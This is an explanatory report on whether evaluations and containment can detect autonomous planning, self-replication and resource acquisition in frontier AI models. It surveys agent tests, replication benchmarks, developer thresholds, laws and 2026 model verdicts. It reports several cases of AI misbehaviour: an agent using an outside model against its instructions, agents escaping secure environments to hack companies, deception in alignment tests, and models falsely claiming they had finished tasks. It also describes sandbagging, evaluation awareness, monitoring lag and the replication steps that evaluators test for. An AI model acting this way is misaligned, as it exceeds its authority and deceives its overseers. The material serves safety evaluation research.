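# Can current containment and evaluation protocols detect autonomous planning and resource acquisition in frontier AI models?

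## What autonomous planning and resource acquisition are, and what detecting them means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before releasing one, developers usually test whether it could cause serious harm, and outside evaluators sometimes run their own tests. Two of the abilities they look for are autonomous planning and resource acquisition. *Autonomous planning* means choosing, ordering and revising many steps towards a goal without human direction. *Resource acquisition* means obtaining things that nobody gave the model: money, computing power, accounts, credentials (such as passwords and access keys) or people's help.

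Both abilities have ordinary uses, and the worry is mostly about what they allow in combination. A plan that runs for weeks needs a computer to run on and money to pay for it. A good planner with no accounts can do little outside its own machine. With money and spare machines, it can work for longer and try more approaches, but a model that loses track of its plan has no use for them. Evaluators therefore tend to test the two abilities together. They are most concerned about *autonomous replication*, in which a model sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists planning and replication among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all.

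### Origins in 2023

The idea of testing for these abilities before release took shape in 2023. That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous abilities that developers should look for. One was long-horizon planning, which meant making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to unexpected obstacles, and doing so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. Another was self-proliferation, which included earning revenue, buying cloud computing with it and running many other AI systems.

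The evaluation organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, gave the first detailed public account of such a test in December. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn it into computing power, install itself on new machines, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

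A language model by itself only produces text, so the researchers put GPT-4 and Claude inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold first sent the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it could take. The model wrote some reasoning (its *chain of thought*) and then a command, such as a line of code or a click on a web page. The scaffold ran the command, added the result to the model's input, and prompted the model for the next step. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an *agent*.

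Kinniment and colleagues set four such agents twelve tasks. At least one agent completed each of the four easiest, such as finding a password in a file system. None completed any of the other eight, which included setting up a language model on a rented server and stealing a consenting student's login details by email. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild, but warned that the result gave little assurance about the next generation of models, or even about the same models with further training or a better scaffold. The models are long out of date, but later tests have kept much of the vocabulary and the basic design.

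### From money to a running copy

Suppose an agent tries to run a second copy of itself on a rented machine. It has to obtain money, pass an identity check, rent the machine, install the copy and keep it running. Some obstacles come from the agent's own planning and others from the outside world, and a test can easily measure only one kind.

A model might get money from freelance work or from crime. The external barriers are clients who want to know whom they are hiring and payment firms that look for fraud. But even a step as simple as setting up somewhere to keep the money requires planning. One of the 2023 agents created a Bitcoin wallet, then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access its credentials.

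The identity check is the clearest case of an outside barrier. When one of the agents tried to sign up with a web-hosting company, a security check deterred it, and at a second company it repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the page. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. But the strength of this barrier depends partly on how well the agent plans. An agent that fails one check could look for a provider with a laxer one, or pay a person to open the account. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model can sometimes make up for a missing ability by outsourcing the work to people.

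The 2023 agents also failed at renting a server, even though they already had an account. One never considered a smaller server than the one it first tried to rent. Another did not save the key it needed to log in. These are simple planning failures, in which the agent did not think one step ahead. A provider's spending limits and abuse monitoring are external constraints on the agent.

To install a copy, the agent needs the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed models guard these, so an agent might have to steal them, but Kinniment and colleagues left theft of the weights out of their definition. They reasoned that someone else might leak or steal the weights, and that an estimate of the danger should still hold if that happens.

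Keeping the copy running is a separate skill from making it. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for self-replication, grades the two on separate scales. The replication scale runs from copying a file within one folder to spreading across a network. The persistence scale starts with a program that stops when the process that launched it stops, and goes up through scheduled restarts to code hidden beneath the operating system. One of the 2023 agents, built on Claude, planned badly on a persistence task. It had to make sure that its own scaffold would always restart after a crash. It wrote a restart script, guessed where the scaffold was stored without checking, and then began testing the script by killing the running scaffold. The researchers had put only a dummy scaffold on that machine, but killing the real one would have shut down the agent.

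### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An agent that could complete the whole chain might never start it. Shevlane and colleagues divide their tests mainly into those for *capability*, what a model can do when it tries, and those for *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. Later work also considers the model's surroundings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses terms from criminal investigation to examine an agent's means, motive and opportunity.

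The 2023 tests illustrate how little a capability test can reveal about propensity. GPT-4 and Claude had both been trained to refuse unethical requests, and they often refused parts of the work. In one run of the email task there were ten refusals, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to plan the work, and let it continue from there. The standing instructions for one agent even made controlling as many resources as possible its ultimate goal. This was a reasonable way to measure ability, but because the testers supplied the motive, no score from such a test can show whether the model would have had one of its own. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly warns that a perfect score on RepliBench, its benchmark of replication skills, would not show that a model would try to replicate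 unprompted, or even that it could.

Propensity can show up even when nobody is testing for it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin recounts a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem by using GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that the testers provided. The account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scoring program checked only the final output, and went online to find a free model from another provider. This is a trivial feat of resource acquisition that would barely register on a capability test, but it is interesting because Opus 4.6 did it unasked and against its instructions.

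Evaluators spend so much effort on capability mainly because a reliable finding of incapacity would rule out the risk. If a model cannot carry out the chain, its inclinations don't matter, and neither do the intentions of a thief with a copy of the weights. As models improve, evaluators can no longer rely on incapacity, and more of the argument for safety has to rest on propensity, which is harder to establish. One success is enough to demonstrate an ability, but showing that a model will reliably leave an ability unused requires evidence from a great many situations, including tempting ones. As Shevlane and colleagues observed, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it.

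### Four questions about detection

People often speak of a test "detecting" a dangerous ability as though this were a single event. It is more useful to split it into four questions:

1. Does the test cover the ability?
2. Does the model show the ability in the test?
3. Does anyone notice?
4. Do they notice in time to act?

The same questions apply to a propensity, with "behaviour" in place of "ability". Detection in the sense that matters for safety needs a yes to all four, so moderate weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, each question had a 90 per cent chance of a yes, given a yes to the ones before, the chance of timely detection would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

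Gaps in what an evaluation covers can be hard to notice. The 2023 researchers knew that their agents often failed to open online accounts, so for most tasks they gave them ready-made accounts. That let them see how the agents handled later steps, but success on those tasks would not have shown that an agent could pass the identity check. Weakness in one area also doesn't imply weakness in related areas. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes performance that varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind did not show how dangerous a model was in the others.

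Whether the model shows what it can do depends on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out its best performance. Testers reword the instructions, improve the scaffold, train the model further on similar tasks or remove its safeguards. Even small changes can make a large difference. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks, an ability that earlier tests had missed. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability in a test, which is called *sandbagging*. This becomes easier with *evaluation awareness*, a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

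Noticing requires a person or program that checks the right thing. Many agent tests hide a string of characters in a target computer and award a point if the agent finds it. This is simple and objective, but any agent that produces the string gets the point, however it did so. Likewise, in the Opus 4.6 case, a scorer that checked only outputs could not have flagged the borrowed model, so somebody had to read the record of the run. Timeliness depends on the *detection lag*, the interval between an agent's first action outside the scope of its task and the moment when someone able to stop it recognises what has happened. An overseer who approves each risky command beforehand can reduce the lag to zero, while one who reads the logs the following week may learn a lot, but too late to prevent what happened.

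A *false negative* is a test result that shows no risk when the risk is there. Failures of coverage, elicitation and noticing all produce false negatives that look alike to the tester, who sees only that the model attempted the task and nothing alarming happened. Chance produces them too. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the laboratory experiments of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), most early steps succeeded, but only 6 to 9 per cent of runs completed the whole chain once copies had to make further copies. If *p* is 6 per cent, a tester who stopped after ten attempts would see them all fail about 54 per cent of the time, and would then wrongly report that the model could not do the task. The 2023 study gave each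 agent one attempt at each task.

Missing an ability early can also prevent a later, better test. AISI has described a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first and worrying results trigger slower work by experts. A model that wrongly looks harmless in the quick tests may never reach the experts, and AISI left open how often such false negatives occur. Testers can also overrate a model by tuning a scaffold on the same tasks they use to test it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart. Overrating a model wastes money and time on safeguards, but underrating it may lead a developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. Evaluators therefore have to set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards, with some allowance for what the test has missed.

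### Containment as a source of evidence

Testing whether an agent can acquire resources means letting it try, and it might succeed. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a badly run test of self-proliferation could, in an extreme case, lead to actual proliferation. Evaluators therefore run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that is often a simulated computer running on a real one. *Containment* is the wider term for everything that keeps an agent's effects inside the test: the sandbox, limits on network access, monitoring, and the ability to stop a run.

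Containment limits harm, and it also produces most of the records from which anyone could notice misbehaviour. A network filter that blocks a forbidden connection can log the attempt, and an overseer who must approve a command has to read it first. A gap in containment is therefore often a gap in detection too, because a way out that nobody thought to close may well be unmonitored.

Tighter containment makes tests less realistic. In the 2023 email task, the overseers diverted the agent's messages to their own addresses and played the part of the student. This protected the student, but the test could not measure whether a real target would have fallen for the message. Looser containment gives better evidence but carries more risk of real harm. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that such harm occurred in 2026, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet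 and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

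## What developers' rules require, and how developers and outside evaluators have judged models

Rules that each developer writes for itself largely determine whether it looks for autonomous planning or resource acquisition and what it does if it finds them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets its own capability thresholds. Developers regularly test for the abilities that have a threshold and publish their conclusions. They may also test for other abilities, but the rules don't commit them to any particular response if the results are worrying.

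### How replication lost its threshold

All three companies at first had a threshold that covered autonomous replication, and all three later removed it.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that Kinniment and colleagues tested that year. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as the current version on 2 December. Crossing the threshold would automatically have required stronger safeguards, but reaching the checkpoint only prompted more testing and quicker preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication, at the level it had first considered, called for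 the next tier of protection. Some accounts date the threshold's removal to February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its whole policy.

Version 3.4 has no such checkpoint either. The changelog does not record when Anthropic dropped it, but the entries for the smaller revisions don't mention it, so Anthropic most likely did so in the February 2026 rewrite. The popular date is therefore probably right for the checkpoint but sixteen months too late for the threshold, which was the part with consequences. In the 2024 revision, Anthropic also narrowed the policy's wording from "containment", which covered a model escaping with its own weights as well as people stealing them, to "security" alone.

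OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category for model autonomy whose upper levels included surviving and replicating in the wild. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracks only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of that version, lists long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging, and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI committed to working on threat models and better tests for all of these, but set no level at which a result would oblige it to act.

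Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that acquires resources on its own and uses them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this threshold in February 2025 and added two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, the ability to work out what would serve a goal, including how to get around the people in charge. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its own circumstances well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. The suggested safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The higher level is for models that such a monitor might not catch.

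There is a decent case for these changes. A copy of a model on a rented server does no harm just by existing. The damage depends on what the copy does and how hard it is to shut down, so a company with a limited number of evaluators might reasonably have them look for something more directly dangerous. But the replication threshold was easier to check than the ones that replaced it. Renting a server, passing an identity check and starting a copy either happen or don't, so an outsider can repeat the test and dispute the result. The threshold would also have given an early warning, because a model might learn to keep itself running on stolen credit long before it could replace a research department. None of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds marks that point.

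### What the current thresholds measure

Anthropic's policy now has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two are "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and "automated R&D in key domains". Anything the company concludes about autonomy has to come under one of the last two.

The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The concern is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Much of the definition depends on how a model is used, so the same model could fall below the threshold as a chatbot and above it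 as an agent with access to the company's code, and no benchmark score could distinguish the two cases. The threshold covers resource acquisition only indirectly, since a model working inside a developer already has computing power and credentials and can do harm by misusing them without acquiring more.

Most of the argument in 2026 has been about the threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research, which the company thinks suits current models best and is easier to assess than other fields. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. They also cross it if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research is a plausible cause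 of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer ordinarily triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so that its "effective" scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a developer progressing at twice the rate would need about an 81-fold increase in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not double the rate, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

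In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the test further. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools brought it back to that speed, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them. Under the July wording this does not cross the threshold, because the overall rate is unchanged and the trend might simply continue. The wording reasonably reflects Anthropic's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, and the company admits that it has found the threshold difficult to define. But the threshold is a poor detector of autonomy, because the measured rate also depends on chips, money and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Models could become far more autonomous while the rate stayed flat.

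OpenAI's self-improvement category is structured similarly. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and one sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model would need to plan well to reach either level, but it would not need to acquire resources such as a bank account.

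Developers have moved away from fixed tests. Anthropic's policy once named its evaluations in advance, but since October 2024 it has required the company to argue, from whatever evidence it thinks best, where a model stands relative to each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The 2026 version keeps this approach. In it, Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

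Fixed rules did have one advantage, because outsiders can recognise a lapse in testing only when there is a rule to compare it with. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that one round of evaluations was three days late, that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in the rules with others it thought better, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company considered the resulting risk small, and it may have been right.

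The 2026 rewrite also changed what the thresholds commit Anthropic to. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies might set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

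### What the law requires

Legal duties address loss of control more directly than the companies' thresholds do. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign must always consider loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test their models, and in most cases have independent evaluators test them too. A signatory must therefore consider self-replication when it assesses a model under the code, even if it has no threshold of its own for it.

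California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include those in which a model evades the control of its developer or user, or commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. The definition covers criminal resource acquisition fairly well, but only when the potential harm meets those thresholds. Developers must also consider whether models they use internally might evade oversight.

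California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law sensibly exempts deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run them. Neither SB 53 nor the European code sets a specific test or passing score for autonomy, so judgments about a model's autonomy still depend on evidence that the developer selects.

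### Verdicts on recent models

The basis for Anthropic's published verdicts has shifted. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, even though its rules required a case addressing that risk only for models above the threshold.

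The September verdicts relied as much on evidence from inside the company as on tests of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release), the model remained far from replacing the company's researchers, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that AI could explain. Test scores inform such a conclusion but cannot establish it, because no evaluation has a model run a research department for a year. Someone has to judge how far success on tasks lasting hours or days would carry over to that work.

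On misalignment, Anthropic relies on all three kinds of support: what its models can do, what they tend to do, and what its safeguards would stop. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, broadly argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour in all circumstances. If misalignment appears only in some circumstances, the report says, monitoring, sandboxes and code review would probably prevent a catastrophe.

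Anthropic's argument is weakest on pervasive hidden misalignment. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to cope with this, so its argument depends heavily on the model not being misaligned in this way. As evidence that it isn't, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately built adversarial training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each is a reason to think the problem is less likely, and together they would be persuasive if they were independent. But the experience with earlier models came partly from similar tests. If those tests share a flaw, for example that models recognise them, several lines of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that its models may be more aware of being evaluated, and better at acting covertly,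 than it believes.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined how much of a problem this was for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's main alignment test, the automated behavioural audit, puts a model through a large number of simulated scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states then reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. On 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts the score was 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the readings connect this awareness to something the model did. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 36 per cent. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. This matters a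 good deal to the verdict. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, but awareness might also make a model play along with a scenario it takes to be fictional, and then it would look worse.

An incident, rather than a test, also led Anthropic to change its main verdict on misalignment in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The alignment tests had not prepared the company for that behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) later reported that the company had extended the tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model so far. That is encouraging, though scenarios modelled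 on past incidents are better suited to catching similar behaviour than unexpected behaviour.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment from outside the companies by Bengio and colleagues, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that a loss of control would require, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The report predates several generations of models and the incidents that made Anthropic less confident.

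### A threshold that Anthropic both has and has not crossed

In November 2026 Anthropic published two verdicts on its AI research threshold that seem to contradict each other. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, does not treat that model as having met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

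Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The system card describes one model, while the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading, and the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. The distinction still affects when outside review is required. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that the company concludes have crossed this threshold. If Anthropic expects a doubling but has not concluded that any of its models has crossed the threshold, the requirement does not clearly apply.

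METR had already examined an earlier stage of the same question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But they suggest that Anthropic's official verdict lagged behind the evidence by some months.

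The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the objection more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and rejects the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold. In his view these decisions come down to "vibes", because the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise a little, and then decides whether the rise is enough. He grants that most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively accepts the one on misalignment. METR's estimate does not settle the argument about research, because if it measures the speed-up compared with working without AI tools, even a factor of 3 might not meet the wording that Anthropic adopted in July. Testing can help establish how much research sped up at Anthropic, but the dispute is also about what the threshold means, which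 testing cannot settle.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators could correct a developer's optimism, but only if they can see enough. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, and that all three can produce false negatives. They propose three access levels:

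- **AL1:** the evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs ("black-box" access), and learn very little else about it.
- **AL2:** they have partial access to the model's workings ("grey-box") and substantial information.
- **AL3:** they have full access, including to the weights ("white-box"), and comprehensive information.

The access level matters because an evaluator at AL1 can do little to find out why a model failed. Fine-tuning the model, or using a version that does not refuse, lets an evaluator rule out some explanations other than inability. An evaluator who can read the model's internal states might notice that the model had identified the task as a test.

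METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release under much tighter limits than it had for the risk report. It had ten business days of access through an API, an online service that lets a program send text to a model and receive its replies. The EU code gives at least twenty business days as an example of adequate time. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. None of the tasks involved obtaining money or accounts. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold or to judge whether the model was well aligned.

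The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The outside findings were consistent with Anthropic's own determination, as its system card said. But METR had far more access for a later review, which was less reassuring about earlier models. The two exercises addressed somewhat different questions, so comparing them doesn't establish that access explains the difference. The comparison does show that the earlier finding of consistency, made with ten days and API access, offers little reassurance.

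Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Weights and unreleased models are valuable, and each additional person or computer with access increases the risk of a leak. Staff also have to set up the access and answer questions, often in the last weeks before a release. Anthropic's policy says the company may redact a risk report to meet legal obligations, protect trade secrets such as training methods, withhold information that someone could use to cause harm, or protect personal privacy. Anthropic also limits access among its own employees. Since July 2026 it has promised to show the full report to at least 200 of them, whereas previously everyone with regular clearance could read it.

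Charnock and colleagues accept that wider access brings security risks and demands on staff, but argue that technical safeguards, and practices from other industries that handle secrets, could probably reduce both. Anthropic's own rules for a full external review partly follow this approach. Reviewers receive every section of the report with only the redactions that the law requires, may have no financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Such arrangements let a company keep information confidential without hiding that it matters to the findings. They are still voluntary in most cases, and they cover risk reports, which come out every three to six months,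 much better than the few days before a new model goes on sale.

### When findings changed what developers did

OpenAI has held back at least one model because of its test results. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

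This is good evidence that testing can work and that a company will sometimes accept the consequences of a bad result. The tests found a propensity, which is harder to find than a capability, and they found it before the model was released to the public. No threshold for autonomy was involved. Alignment is not a tracked category in the 2025 framework, and the company acted on its own standards. The case does not show how often such tests miss something. GPT-6.1's problems were evidently plain enough for testing to reveal, and a model that hid them better might have been released on schedule.

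OpenAI had slowed down the previous month for different reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its 2025 framework had called for a halt in development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The evidence indicated only that Astra might have reached that level, and OpenAI let some Astra training and evaluation continue under its strictest security controls while many other workloads stayed on hold.

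The same document describes a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on the uses and training runs it thought riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Now detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each *token* (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If it looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent call and should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

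Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, plus however long it acted before the detectors reacted. That is much faster than reviewing the logs a week later, but an agent could still do a lot in an hour, since software can try a stolen password in a second. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company planned to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together, which would make monitoring during training and testing part of the rules.

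Anthropic went further at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or obliged, to withhold it when they see warning signs. The pause covers general release, so it does not by itself address models at work inside the company, where Anthropic, in its policy, expects the danger of sabotage to appear first.

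## Controlled tests of replication and resource acquisition

The three big developers have dropped their thresholds for autonomous replication, but other researchers still test for it. Some use *component tests*, which measure one skill at a time, such as opening an account or copying a model to a new machine. Others run *end-to-end tests*, in which an agent has to do the whole job. Component tests are easier to run safely, and they show where a model gets stuck. But the danger comes from a model completing the whole job, so anyone who relies on component scores has to estimate how well it would combine the steps.

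### Building a component test

Test designers start from the outcome they fear and work backwards, much as safety engineers do with a *fault tree*. A fault tree is a diagram that shows a failure at the top, such as a reactor overheating, and the events that could lead to it below. Some events cause the failure only in combination, while others can each cause it alone. The designers keep splitting events until each branch ends in something small enough to give an agent as a task.

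For AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, the institute used a modified fault tree to divide replication into four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights from the place where its developer keeps them;
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
- replicating onto that computing power, so that a copy actually works there;
- persistence, which means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

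The four domains contain 20 task families, with 86 tasks in all. (AISI's announcement also gives a total of 65, without explaining the difference.) In one family, the agent must move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. In another, it must open an account with Amazon's cloud service and pass the email and text message checks. In the recursive replication family, the agent must set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy must then do the same.

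AISI ran all the tests in a sandbox and, where it could, used simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. Scores on tasks that use these simulations therefore measure how the agent handles the simulated service. A real cloud provider may have fraud checks that the simulation lacks, and it can change those checks when it notices a new way to evade them.

AISI tested seven frontier models and reported their results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. No model could do everything that replication requires.

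The models did best where the interface was well defined. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a server of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money (other researchers test fundraising by having agents run simulated businesses). They had more trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting weights past realistic defences.

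All seven failed the identity check completely. They had to fool a simple version of banks' "know your customer" checks by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card. Agents often tried to draw the card with graphics code, and the results were crude. AISI expected scores to rise soon because better image generators came out just after it ran the test. The failure was therefore weak evidence about later models, although Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such checks were still a barrier.

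Models sometimes failed RepliBench tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models report that they had finished tasks they had not started, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or notice they were in a simulation and refuse to continue.

### What a score of 50 per cent means

Pass@10 is a generous measure because a model that fails about 14 out of 15 attempts can score 50 per cent. If the ten attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a score of 50 per cent means that (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.067.

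The model might also be much better than that. If the score is an average over several tasks, a model that always solves half of them and never solves the other half also scores 50 per cent, and its average success rate on a single attempt is 50 per cent too. So the same score is compatible with any average single-attempt rate from about 7 per cent, for a model that is unreliable at every task, to 50 per cent, for this one. These two models would call for different precautions, but the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

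How well pass@10 measures a skill depends on the consequences of failure. An agent installing software on a machine it controls can get a command wrong nine times and lose only a few minutes. An agent showing a bank a forged identity card may get only one or two attempts before the bank blocks it. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure of the first skill but overstates the second. It still makes sense for a safety test to err toward overstating ability.

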